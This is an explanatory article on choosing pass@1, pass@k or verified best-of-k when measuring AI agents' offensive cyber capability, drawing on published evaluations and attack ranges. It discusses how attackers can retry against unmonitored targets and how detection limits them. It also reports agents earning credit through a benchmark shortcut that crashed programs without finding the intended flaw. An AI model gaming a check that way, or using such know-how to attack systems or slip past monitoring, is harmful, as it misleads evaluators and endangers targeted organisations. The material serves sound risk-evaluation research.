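# Choosing between pass@1, pass@k and verified best-of-k when measuring AI offensive cyber risk

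## What the three metrics count

An offensive cyber evaluation measures how well an AI system can find or exploit flaws in software. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups run these evaluations to judge how much a model would help someone attack real systems. The system is usually an agent, a language model connected to tools such as a command line and a debugger, which works through a task in many steps. Evaluators give the agent a set of tasks and count how many it solves. The count depends on how many attempts they allow, because an agent that fails a task once may solve it on the next attempt under the same conditions.

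An attempt is one run of an agent on one task, from a fresh start. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, according to the benchmark's grader. Verified best-of-k is the chance that an attacker who makes k attempts picks out a correct result using a check they can run themselves.

### Why one attempt succeeds and the next fails

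A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but attempts can still differ because rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests shift the probabilities slightly from one run to the next.

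*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much results vary between runs. It tested three models, each in two agent programs and at two temperature settings, ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. Two attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. One attempt then searched a single file for a particular piece of code and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory, read more of the code, and fixed the bug. Each step of an agent builds on the output of earlier steps, so a trivial early difference in wording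 had led to a different strategy.

These experiments used open-weight models on repair tasks, so the spread may well differ in size for a frontier model on cyber tasks. The mechanism should still apply, since a search for a vulnerability also depends on where the agent looks first. Glazunov and Brand (2024), who built Google's vulnerability-research framework Project Naptime, had hoped that a model could weigh several hypotheses within one attempt. They found this very inefficient and recommended several independent attempts instead.

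### What counts as a success

Counting successes requires an observable sign that an attempt succeeded. For flaws in how a program handles memory, the usual sign is a crash, in which the program stops abnormally on some input. A proof of concept is an input or script that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it. Developers can compile a tool called a sanitizer into a program to make it stop and report memory misuse as soon as it happens, even if the program would otherwise have kept running. In some exercises, the designer hides a secret string called a flag in the target, and the agent proves its success by capturing the flag and submitting it.

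A verifier is any automatic check that accepts or rejects an output. A benchmark's grader is one, and an attacker may have one too. The two may differ in quality, and much of the disagreement about metrics comes from that difference.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 for a given task is the probability p that one attempt succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that p is a fixed but unknown number for a given agent, task and grader, even though the outcome varies between attempts. A different agent can have a different p on the same task.

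If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

An agent with p = 0.08 has a pass@1 of 8%. The chance that it fails all twenty attempts is 0.92^20, or about 19%, so its pass@20 is about 81%.

Published evaluations use different values of k. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists k = 3 for Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges; k = 12 for OpenAI's system card on o3 and o4-mini; and k = 30 for Anthropic's system card on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a task with p = 0.08, the same agent would score 22% at k = 3, 63% at k = 12 and 92% at k = 30.

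Each task has its own p, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average of the per-task values. Putting the benchmark's average pass@1 into the formula gives a wrong answer because tasks differ in difficulty. The value of p also depends on how long each attempt may run. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that agents solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only once the budget per task reached 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. An evaluator who stops attempts early therefore gets a low p, and readers cannot detect this from k. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, recommends large token budgets for recent models.

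Evaluations of commercial agents often add a fourth metric, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. It measures consistency, which matters to customers but little to an attacker who needs only one attempt to succeed.

### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

Nobody knows p, so evaluators make n attempts at a task, count c successes, and estimate. The obvious method is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, showed that this gives answers that are too low on average. They took pass@k from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues (2019) and proposed a different estimator, which most of the field now uses:

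estimated pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts and the evaluator wants pass@10. A random group of ten of these attempts misses the first success with probability 10/20 and then the second with probability 9/19, so it misses both 24% of the time. The pass@10 estimate is therefore 76%. Putting c/n = 0.10 into the simple formula gives 1 - 0.9^10, or 65%.

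The gap arises because the simple formula in effect draws ten attempts from the twenty with replacement, so the draws can include fewer than ten different attempts. The 2021 estimator draws without replacement. Each group of k different attempts is a set of k independent attempts, so it fails entirely with probability (1 - p)^k. The share of all-failure groups therefore equals (1 - p)^k on average, whatever n is. This property, called unbiasedness, allows a fair comparison between evaluations that made different numbers of attempts.

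The unbiased estimator is correct on average, but its 76% is not necessarily closer to the truth in any one case. If the true p were exactly 0.10, the true pass@10 would be 65%, which the simple formula gives whenever the agent succeeds exactly twice in twenty attempts. But twenty attempts often produce one, three or no successes. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the simple formula gives about 57%, while the unbiased estimator gives 65%. The evaluator sees only one outcome and cannot tell whether its success rate matches the true p.

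*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the estimator: the n attempts must be independent draws from the model for the same prompt, and n must be reasonably large relative to k. Giving the agent notes from its earlier failures breaks the independence condition. The estimator is undefined when k exceeds n, and when k = n it can return only 0 or 1 for each task, depending on whether any attempt succeeded. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), an evaluation of agents on 104 penetration-testing challenges (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses), reports pass@k in this k = n form, as the number of challenges solved in at least one of k complete passes. This form is also unbiased, but it varies more from one evaluation to the next than an estimate from a larger n.

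### Verified best-of-k

Pass@k gives credit when at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues (2021) described it as the best of k samples, picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests. In an evaluation, the grader is that oracle, but an attacker has to find the successful output with whatever check is available.

How much the attacker loses depends on the check's errors. Let a be the chance that the attacker's verifier accepts a correct output, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The attacker keeps making attempts until the verifier accepts something or k attempts have gone. Any one attempt yields an accepted output with probability q = pa + (1 - p)f, and it follows that

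verified best-of-k = (pa / q) × (1 - (1 - q)^k)

The term pa/q is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. The rest of the expression is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of k attempts.

A perfect verifier has a = 1 and f = 0, so q equals p and the formula reduces to pass@k. If the verifier is also cheap to run, an attacker can achieve the full pass@k rate in practice. A verifier that accepts everything has a = f = 1, and the formula reduces to p, which is pass@1, for any k. An attacker who has no verifier and picks one of the k outputs at random also succeeds with probability p, however large k is, because on average a fraction p of the outputs are correct.

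Real verifiers lie somewhere in between. Suppose the agent with p = 0.08 has a verifier that accepts every correct output and 10% of the wrong ones. Wrong outputs are so much more common that they make up more than half of what it accepts, and verified best-of-20 is 45%, compared with a pass@20 of 81%. Further attempts hardly help, because verified best-of-k cannot exceed pa/q, here about 47%, however large k becomes.

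Chen and colleagues reported all three cases on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample each, and 77.5% with 100 samples each, using the unit tests to pick the right one. When they instead picked the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. The model's confidence, used as a kind of verifier, therefore recovered about a sixth of the gain achieved with the unit tests.

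*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found a wider gap on competition mathematics, where answers could not be checked automatically. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the share for which common selection methods picked a correct answer rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

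An evaluator cannot reuse one measurement of f for every model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often, and recommends measuring the check's error rate again whenever the model changes. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, that weaker models fare worse against imperfect checks, because their paper measures pa/q, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. A weak model produces few correct outputs, so this share can be low even if each of its wrong outputs is less likely to pass.

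### The dispute

Researchers disagree about which metric describes the risk. Wei and colleagues argue that measuring a single attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can retry. Cyberattacks can pay well, and it is usually obvious when one has worked, so an attacker can fund many attempts and recognize the one that succeeds. The gains can be large where a check exists: Brown and colleagues raised one model's score on real software-repair tasks from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Other researchers object that counting the best of many attempts hides what it takes to find it. Milletarì and Kundu note that succeeding through retries can take a great deal of time and computation on long tasks. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to wrong outputs that pass the check, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten even when computation was free. Their reasoning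 can apply to cyber tasks, but the figure of ten should not be carried over, because it comes from small programming exercises checked by unit tests.

Both positions accept the arithmetic, and Benedikt Stroebl co-wrote both the paper that urges evaluators to count retries and the paper on the limits of retrying. The positions differ on an assumption about the attacker's situation. Wei and colleagues write that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers", which is close to true when the goal is to capture a flag. It is much less clear for an agent that searches a large code base and returns a list of suspected flaws, because someone must filter out the false positives. Wei and colleagues also grant that retrying needs a target that the attacker can reset or copy, and they set k = 1 where a failed attempt changes the target.

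## Decide how many attempts the attacker has

How often an attacker can retry depends mostly on the target. If the target is a program that anyone can download, the attacker can run it on their own computer and fail thousands of times without anybody knowing, so only money and time limit k. An attacker usually cannot copy a live service, so the evaluator has to find out what a failed attempt does to it. If a website ignores failed requests, each attempt is in practice like the first. But a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a company whose staff notice an intrusion may block the attacker or fix the flaw.

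| Target | Effect of a failed attempt | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Software the attacker can run on their own machine | None, and nobody sees it | Pass@k, or verified best-of-k if the attacker's check is imperfect, with k set by the attacker's budget |
| Live service that nobody monitors | Usually none | Pass@k, with k also limited by how long the flaw stays open |
| Live service with monitoring | An alarm, some of the time | A value between pass@1 and pass@k that depends on how often an alarm stops the attack |
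| Target that locks, or whose defenders respond, after any failure | The attack ends | Pass@1 |

### Stateful and non-stateful targets

Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if its behavior depends on the attacker's earlier actions and the attacker cannot reset it. One of their examples is a server that blocks an address after a suspicious query. A target is non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or if many identical copies of it exist.

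The attacker gets only one chance at a stateful target but can first spend computing power improving the agent by practicing on similar targets. Pass@1 measures the agent's success rate after that practice. On a non-stateful target, the attacker can also spend computing power on retries, and pass@k measures the success rate with those retries included.

Their experiment gave a hypothetical attacker the equivalent of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, at a cost of under $36, and no help from human experts or stronger models. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, and attempted 36 challenges from InterCode CTF, a benchmark built from a competition for high-school students. Each attempt could last up to 20 rounds, where a round is one message from the model plus the result of any command it issued. The average pass@1 was 0.58.

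The budget covered up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds each, or 5 attempts of 50 rounds. The attacker could also spend it on improving the agent. One method, self-training, trains the model further on its own successful attempts at practice tasks. Another, workflow refinement, has the model rewrite the agent's procedure and keeps the version that does best on the practice tasks. Either method left enough for only about three attempts at the real tasks. The best use of the budget raised the score from a baseline of 0.58 to above 0.81, a relative gain of more than 40%.

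Most of that gain required retries. The original agent left an average of 16.2 of the 36 tasks unsolved in a single attempt, and refining its workflow twice beforehand reduced that by three, to 13.2. Allowing more than 40 rounds per attempt brought no further gain. Giving the original agent ten attempts reduced the number of unsolved tasks by about eight, from 15.1 (in a separate tally) to 7.0.

These figures come from a small model on easy tasks. On the 200 harder challenges of the NYU CTF benchmark, the same agent solved an average of only 6.5 per attempt, so the 40% gain may not carry over to other models or tasks. Wei and colleagues obtained their stateful results by scoring the same resettable challenges on a single attempt, and none of the challenges locked an account or raised an alarm. Their pass@1 therefore measures how well an agent does without retries, which is only part of what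 determines its performance against a target that reacts.

The choice of k can also change which agent looks more dangerous. A version of the model trained for ten passes over its own successes had a higher pass@1 on the practice tasks than the original, but a lower pass@k at larger k, because its attempts had become more alike. An evaluator who reported only pass@1 would rank the retrained version as more dangerous, even though an attacker with many retries would do better with the original. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise both k and the number of rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

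### Attackers who learn from failed attempts

Pass@k assumes that every attempt starts from scratch, but an attacker can learn from earlier failures. Prompt refinement, which does this, gained the most under the eight-hour budget. After each failure, the model read the record of the attempt and wrote short notes on what to stop doing and what to try next. The attacker's program added these notes to the instructions for the next attempt. Because the notes make each attempt depend on earlier ones, Wei and colleagues counted the tasks solved by the kth attempt.

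One study concludes that pass@k from repeated sampling does not fully capture the threat, because an attacker can easily adopt a better strategy, such as refinement. The reasoning is sound, but the measured advantage is small. After ten attempts, refinement left 6.7 of the 36 tasks unsolved and independent attempts left 7.0. The gap was widest after five attempts, when refinement left 8.0 unsolved and independent attempts left 8.9. Refinement also uses more of the budget per attempt, so the same budget covered at most 15 refined attempts.

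Notes from earlier work can also mislead an agent. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a real security incident in which investigators gave an agent three website directories from an earlier scan. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, stayed with those directories and found nothing. A human investigator started again with a broader scan and found the entry point in about five minutes. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that an agent with notes will beat one without them. It is safer to run the refinement loop as a separate condition, treat the whole loop as one attempt, and repeat it from a fresh start.

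### Retrying against live websites

The main part of the study by Wiz Research and Irregular, two security companies, used ten laboratory websites modeled on real incidents. Each contained a flaw and a hidden flag, and an experienced human tester solved them all before the companies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models solved the same nine challenges. On six, a success cost less than $1, counting failed attempts. On the other three, the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of attempts, at about $2 per attempt.

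The companies argue that these three challenges should count as solved, because four or five attempts are likely to find the flag. The arithmetic supports them. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 76% with four attempts and 83% with five. At 60%, it is 97% with four attempts.

These odds assume that the attacker knows which website to attack. In a second test, the companies gave the agents the domain that hosted all ten challenges and asked them to find any flaws they could. The agents jumped between sites and followed fewer leads in depth. They no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. A pass@k measured on a single named target doesn't measure the work of choosing a target.

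The study uses cost per success as its main metric and describes it as appropriate when attackers can target many systems, retry without consequence, and need only occasional success. Each of these conditions excludes some attackers.

- **Many systems.** If an attacker makes one attempt at each of 100 unrelated companies, and p is 0.3 at each, they can expect about 30 successes. Even pass@1 implies serious harm in that case, since an alarm at one company does not protect the others unless the defenders share what they learn.
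- **Retries without consequence.** This holds for software that the attacker can copy, and for live targets where nobody notices or reacts to a failure.
- **Occasional success.** A criminal group may be satisfied with whichever victim it reaches. An attacker who wants the documents of one particular ministry has a single target, and that target's reaction limits the number of attempts.

Wiz Research and Irregular justify the second condition by writing that the low number of repeats "is unlikely to raise monitoring alarms", but they give no measurement of this. Each attempt may also send many requests, so four or five attempts can involve far more than four or five contacts with the target. The agent in the incident investigation made hundreds of tool calls in one failed session, although agents solved two of the laboratory challenges in 6 and 23 steps.

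AISI offers more direct evidence in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which describes a two-week test of its own research platform. The AI agents worked in a staging environment, a separate copy of the platform with the same detection systems, and started with an ordinary researcher's access. Several models found and exploited critical flaws. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, but a more advanced monitoring system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic.

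The claim that repeated attempts go unnoticed therefore seems reasonable for a lightly monitored target but doubtful for a well-monitored one, where the repetition itself can alert defenders. AISI does not report how many attempts the agents made or what share the monitoring caught, so the exercise does not provide a detection rate.

### When some failures are detected

A simple model covers the cases between a single attempt and unlimited retries. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d, and detection ends the attack. Let S be the chance that the attacker succeeds before being detected. The attacker either succeeds on the first attempt, with probability p, or fails without being noticed, with probability (1 - p)(1 - d), and is then back where they started with the same chance S. So

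S = p + (1 - p)(1 - d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + d - pd)

The table below is illustrative because d is assumed, not measured. Its rows use success rates of 8% (from the earlier examples), 30% (the lower end of the web results) and 60%.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 100% | 47% | 15% | 8% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
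| 0.60 | 100% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

When d = 1, every failure ends the attack and S equals pass@1. When d = 0, the attacker can retry forever and will eventually succeed if p is above zero. The attacker's odds of success over the whole campaign are the odds for one attempt divided by d. At p = 0.3, the odds for one attempt are 3 to 7. If defenders catch one failure in ten (d = 0.1), the campaign odds are 30 to 7, a success probability of 81%.

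Detection hurts a weak agent more than a strong one. With d = 0.1, an agent with p = 0.3 keeps most of the benefit of retrying, but one with p = 0.08 succeeds less than half the time. The same model can help an evaluator choose k. At p = 0.3, unlimited retries are worth about as much as 4.7 attempts with no risk of detection, so pass@5 is a fair summary and pass@30 would exaggerate the threat. The equivalent is 7.5 attempts at p = 0.08, and it approaches 1/d, or 10, for very hard tasks.

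If the attacker can make only k attempts, the success probability for unlimited attempts has to be multiplied by 1 - [(1 - p)(1 - d)]^k. With a 30% chance of success (p = 0.3) and a 10% chance of detection (d = 0.1) per attempt, an attacker with five attempts succeeds 73% of the time, compared with a pass@5 of 83% without detection.

The model assumes that p and d stay constant, but p rises if the attacker learns from undetected failures, and d rises if the defender becomes suspicious. As with pass@k, evaluators have to apply the formula to each task before averaging.

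In the formula, d is the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack, which is lower than the chance that some system records an alert. If monitoring flags half of all failed attempts and staff act in time on a fifth of those alerts, d is 0.1. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports a warning from Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that detecting attacks by recent models would help only if defenders reacted in time.

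Defenders may also catch an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. If they interrupt such attempts with probability e, the attacker's overall chance of success becomes S × (1 - e). The reduction is small for an attack that takes seconds but can be large for an intrusion that lasts many hours.

### AISI's simulated network attack

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports results on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks). The range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged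 16 steps.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

The claim that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve the range rests on at least one success in ten attempts, which is pass@10 measured with n = 10. The results of 3 and 6 out of 10 estimate pass@1, which is more useful for tracking progress. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, pass@1 doubled between April and May, while pass@10 rose only from 97% to almost 100%. Ten attempts give a rough estimate of either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's May report.

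Whether a real attacker could achieve the pass@10 figure depends on the target. Evaluators can reset the range after each failure, but an attacker cannot copy or reset another company's network, so a real network would be a stateful target if anyone was monitoring it. AISI states that the range has no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that the model is not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

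The lack of defenders affects pass@1 as well as pass@k. An agent that uses up to 100 million tokens in one attempt can make many mistakes, and on this range it is not penalized for any of them. The 30% is therefore the single-attempt success rate against an undefended network. The rate could be lower on a monitored network, so pass@1 from this range is not a lower bound on the risk to a defended company. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

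AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network with stronger access controls, encrypted or signed internal traffic and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The range ran automated endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that looks for malicious activity, but it had no security operations team or incident responders. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed attempt (12 of 12 and 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

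When an agent succeeds on every attempt, pass@1 and pass@k are equal, so the number of attempts doesn't matter. The remaining unknown is e, the chance that defenders interrupt an attempt that would have worked, and a range without defenders cannot measure it. The median GPT-6.2 Astra attempt took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team time to act. According to Help Net Security, Haigh cautioned that the test does not show a model could evade a capable security operations team.

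Evaluators can test evasion separately from attack skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its network attack challenges, but 52% and 51% on its evasion challenges. These results suggest that a higher success rate on an undefended range need not mean better evasion. The scores come from separate short challenges, so evaluators cannot use them as values of d or e in the formula.

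### Separate offline discovery from live delivery

Many intrusions combine work the attacker can repeat freely with work they cannot. Suppose a company runs a commercial program on its servers. An attacker can buy the same program, search it for a flaw, and test a proof of concept on their own machine as often as they like. But when they attack the company's live server, a failure may raise an alarm. Scoring the whole intrusion with a single k gives a wrong answer because the two stages allow different numbers of attempts.

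For example, suppose one attempt finds a usable flaw with probability 0.08, the attacker can test perfectly whether it works, and delivery then succeeds with probability 0.5. At least one of twenty discovery attempts succeeds 81% of the time. If the attacker has only one chance at delivery, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.81 × 0.5, or about 41%. If defenders catch only one failed delivery in ten and the attacker retries until caught, delivery eventually succeeds 91% of the time and the whole attack 74% of the time.

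Treating the two stages as one task would give a pass@1 of 0.08 × 0.5, or 4%, about a tenth of the 41%. Applying k = 20 to the combined task gives 56%, which is too high because the attacker cannot make up to twenty deliveries unnoticed. Calculating the stages separately is also imperfect because it treats them as independent. A flaw that works on the attacker's copy may fail on the live server because the version or configuration differs, and every delivery attempt would then fail for the same reason.

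For a website or a cloud platform, discovery may itself be a live stage, because the attacker usually has neither the source code nor a copy, so every probe reaches the real system. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can partly get around this by gathering information about the target and building an imitation to practice on. How much that helps depends on how closely the imitation matches the target.

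The owner of the system is in a better position than an outside attacker. In the cloud exercise, AISI had models review its own source code and probe its staging environment, neither of which an outsider would normally have access to. Such results show what a defender can find with repeated attempts, or what an insider with the same access might find. An evaluator who uses them to estimate the risk from outsiders has to account for the difference in access.

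Elapsed time limits discovery less than it limits an attack on a live network. An attacker can run twenty discovery attempts at once on separate copies of the target, so discovery can take little longer than the slowest attempt. Twenty simultaneous attempts against one live network would all face the same monitoring, and a single alarm could end them all.

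## Check what the automatic verifier proves

After choosing k, an evaluator still has to examine the check that decides which attempts succeeded, because pass@k counts whatever that check accepts. Results from Google's Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand described in June 2024, show how much an automatic check can add to an agent's score and how a gap in the check can inflate that score.

### Project Naptime

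Naptime gave a language model a source-code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, all tools that human security researchers use. One of its design principles, perfect verification, was to set tasks so that software can confirm a solution with certainty. The independent attempts that Glazunov and Brand recommended depend on such verification, because something has to pick out the successful one.

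For C and C++ programs, AddressSanitizer provided the confirmation. It has the compiler add a test around memory operations that might be unsafe, and a failed test stops the program with an error report. When the Naptime agent claimed success, a separate controller checked whether the program had crashed.

Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The original test shows the model a whole source file and asks for one input, without letting it write out its reasoning. Naptime allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

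| Test | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | Tools, 1 attempt | Tools, 10 attempts | Tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

In the buffer overflow tests, the model has to overrun a fixed-size area of memory so that the program prints a score it could never print in normal use. One attempt with tools scored far higher than twenty without them. The 0.20 score without tools still overstates the model's ability, because every success was a partial solution worth half a point, which the model earned when the length of its answer fell within a certain four-byte range. Without tools, the model did not fully solve any test in twenty attempts.

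In the memory corruption tests, the model has to crash a generated program. With one attempt, it scored 0.32 without tools and 0.36 with them. Nineteen more attempts without tools added 0.10. Tools and retries together added 0.44 to the initial 0.32, so about 0.30 of the gain appeared only when the agent had both. This is probably because a model that answers in one step tends to repeat itself across attempts, while attempts with tools can follow different leads.

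This comparison doesn't show which tool mattered, because Naptime also gave the model room to reason and feedback from the running program. An agent with tools can also retry within a single attempt by testing an input, seeing it fail and trying another, so its pass@1 is the success rate of a short search.

The last row of the table exists because Glazunov and Brand read the successful attempts and found a shortcut. Some of the generated programs contained a function designed to crash the program on an unexpected character. An agent could pass the test by supplying such a character, without finding the memory flaw, because the controller checked only for a crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed the line that caused this crash and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score with tools fell by 0.04 at one attempt, 0.18 at ten and 0.21 at twenty.

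The size of the drop varied between models. At twenty attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.56 to 0.39, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. Some of this is due to chance, because the second set of scores came from new attempts.

### How false passes accumulate

The pattern in GPT-4 Turbo's scores is what arithmetic predicts. Suppose a task is beyond the agent, so that every output is wrong, and the check accepts a wrong output with probability f on each attempt. All k attempts avoid a false pass with probability (1 - f)^k, so

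chance of at least one false pass = 1 - (1 - f)^k

| Chance of a false pass per attempt (f) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 89% | 99% | almost 100% |

A verifier that wrongly accepts one in a hundred failed attempts has little effect on pass@1, but at k = 100 the agent gets credit for most of the tasks it cannot do.

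If an agent solves a task with probability p per attempt, and the check wrongly passes a failed attempt with probability f, the recorded pass@k is 1 - [(1 - p)(1 - f)]^k. With p = 0.08 and f = 0.02, the recorded pass@20 is 87% and the true value is 81%. With p = 0 and the same check, the recorded value is 33% and the true value is zero. The inflation is therefore largest on the hardest tasks, which are the ones an evaluator would cite as evidence of a new capability.

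Verifier errors are rarely spread evenly over a benchmark. In CyberSecEval 2, only some programs contained the shortcut. Suppose one task in ten has a shortcut that an attempt finds half the time, and the other nine have none. The average f is 0.05, but false passes cannot exceed 10% of the benchmark. If f were 0.05 on every task, 64% of impossible tasks would have a false pass after twenty attempts. An evaluator who knows only a check's average error rate therefore cannot work out how much it inflates pass@k. It is more informative to read the accepted outputs, starting with tasks that the agent solved only once in many attempts.

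### Crashes from the wrong flaw

Testing an input on a program before and after a patch catches many shallow crashes. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects, given a text description of each flaw and the source code. An input passes if it causes a sanitizer crash in the version before the patch but not in the version after it. Naptime's shortcut would have failed this check, because a deliberate stop on an odd character would crash both versions.

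The comparison still does not identify which flaw caused the crash. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, gave the model GLM-5.3 one attempt at every task, and 1,286 of the 1,507 attempts passed (85.3%). After comparing each crash with the crash report for the intended flaw, they judged that 89 passes came from a different flaw and that there was too little evidence to decide on another 10. Counting those 99 as failures lowers the pass rate to 78.8%.

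One of the 89 involved HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text. The task was about a flaw in the code that reads one kind of font table, but the agent's input crashed the code that reads another kind of font data. The input passed because the later version of HarfBuzz also fixed that second flaw.

These counts give rough values for a, the chance that the check accepts a correct output, and f, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Of 1,207 final inputs that triggered the intended flaw, the check accepted 1,187, or 98%. Of 213 that crashed the program through some other flaw, it accepted 89, or 42%. Despite the high f, only 7% of passes were wrong, because GLM-5.3 usually found the intended flaw. If only half of an agent's crashes came from the intended flaw, about 30% of its passes would be wrong at the same a and f.

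The estimates are provisional because the data come from one attempt by one model. In addition, a language model and a rule that matched crash reports made nearly all the judgments, and no humans independently validated them.

The tasks caused some of the errors. Ding and Wu found 110 tasks in which the description and the patch pointed to a different flaw from the one in the crash report. On those tasks, 28 of the 70 passes (40%) came from the wrong flaw, compared with 3.7% of passes on tasks where they found no inconsistency.

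CyberGym's check also rejects some outputs that would be valuable to an attacker. An input fails if it crashes both the unpatched and patched versions, even though it may have exposed an incomplete patch or an unknown flaw. When Wang and colleagues followed up such inputs, they found 17 incomplete patches and 10 previously unknown flaws.

### From a crash to control

A crash proves that a flaw exists and that the agent can reach it. The attacker may still be unable to do anything except stop the program. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measure how much further an agent gets. Their benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and gives the agent the patch for each flaw. It divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, called flags, in five tiers. (These flags are marks on a scorecard, unlike the secret strings in other exercises.)

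The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each of two models reached each tier in at least one of three attempts. Each attempt was limited to 300 turns, where a turn is one model response plus one tool call.

| Tier | What the check confirms | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | What a pass means for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flawed code | The patched code ran | 41 | 41 | None by itself |
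| Triggering the flaw | The vulnerable version crashes or exits differently from the fixed one | 37 | 27 | The attacker may be able to stop the program |
| Limited memory control | The exploit reads, writes or forges data inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | A building block, with the sandbox still in place |
| General memory control | The exploit locates, reads or writes memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | Data held by the program may be exposed or altered |
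| Control of execution | The program jumps where the exploit directs it, or runs the attacker's code | 18 | 1 | The attacker controls the program |

The sandbox confines a corrupted memory access to one region. GPT-5.5's single result in the last row was a redirected jump. GPT-5.5 did not run its own code on any flaw in this setup, but it did on one flaw when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's Codex program to run the agent.

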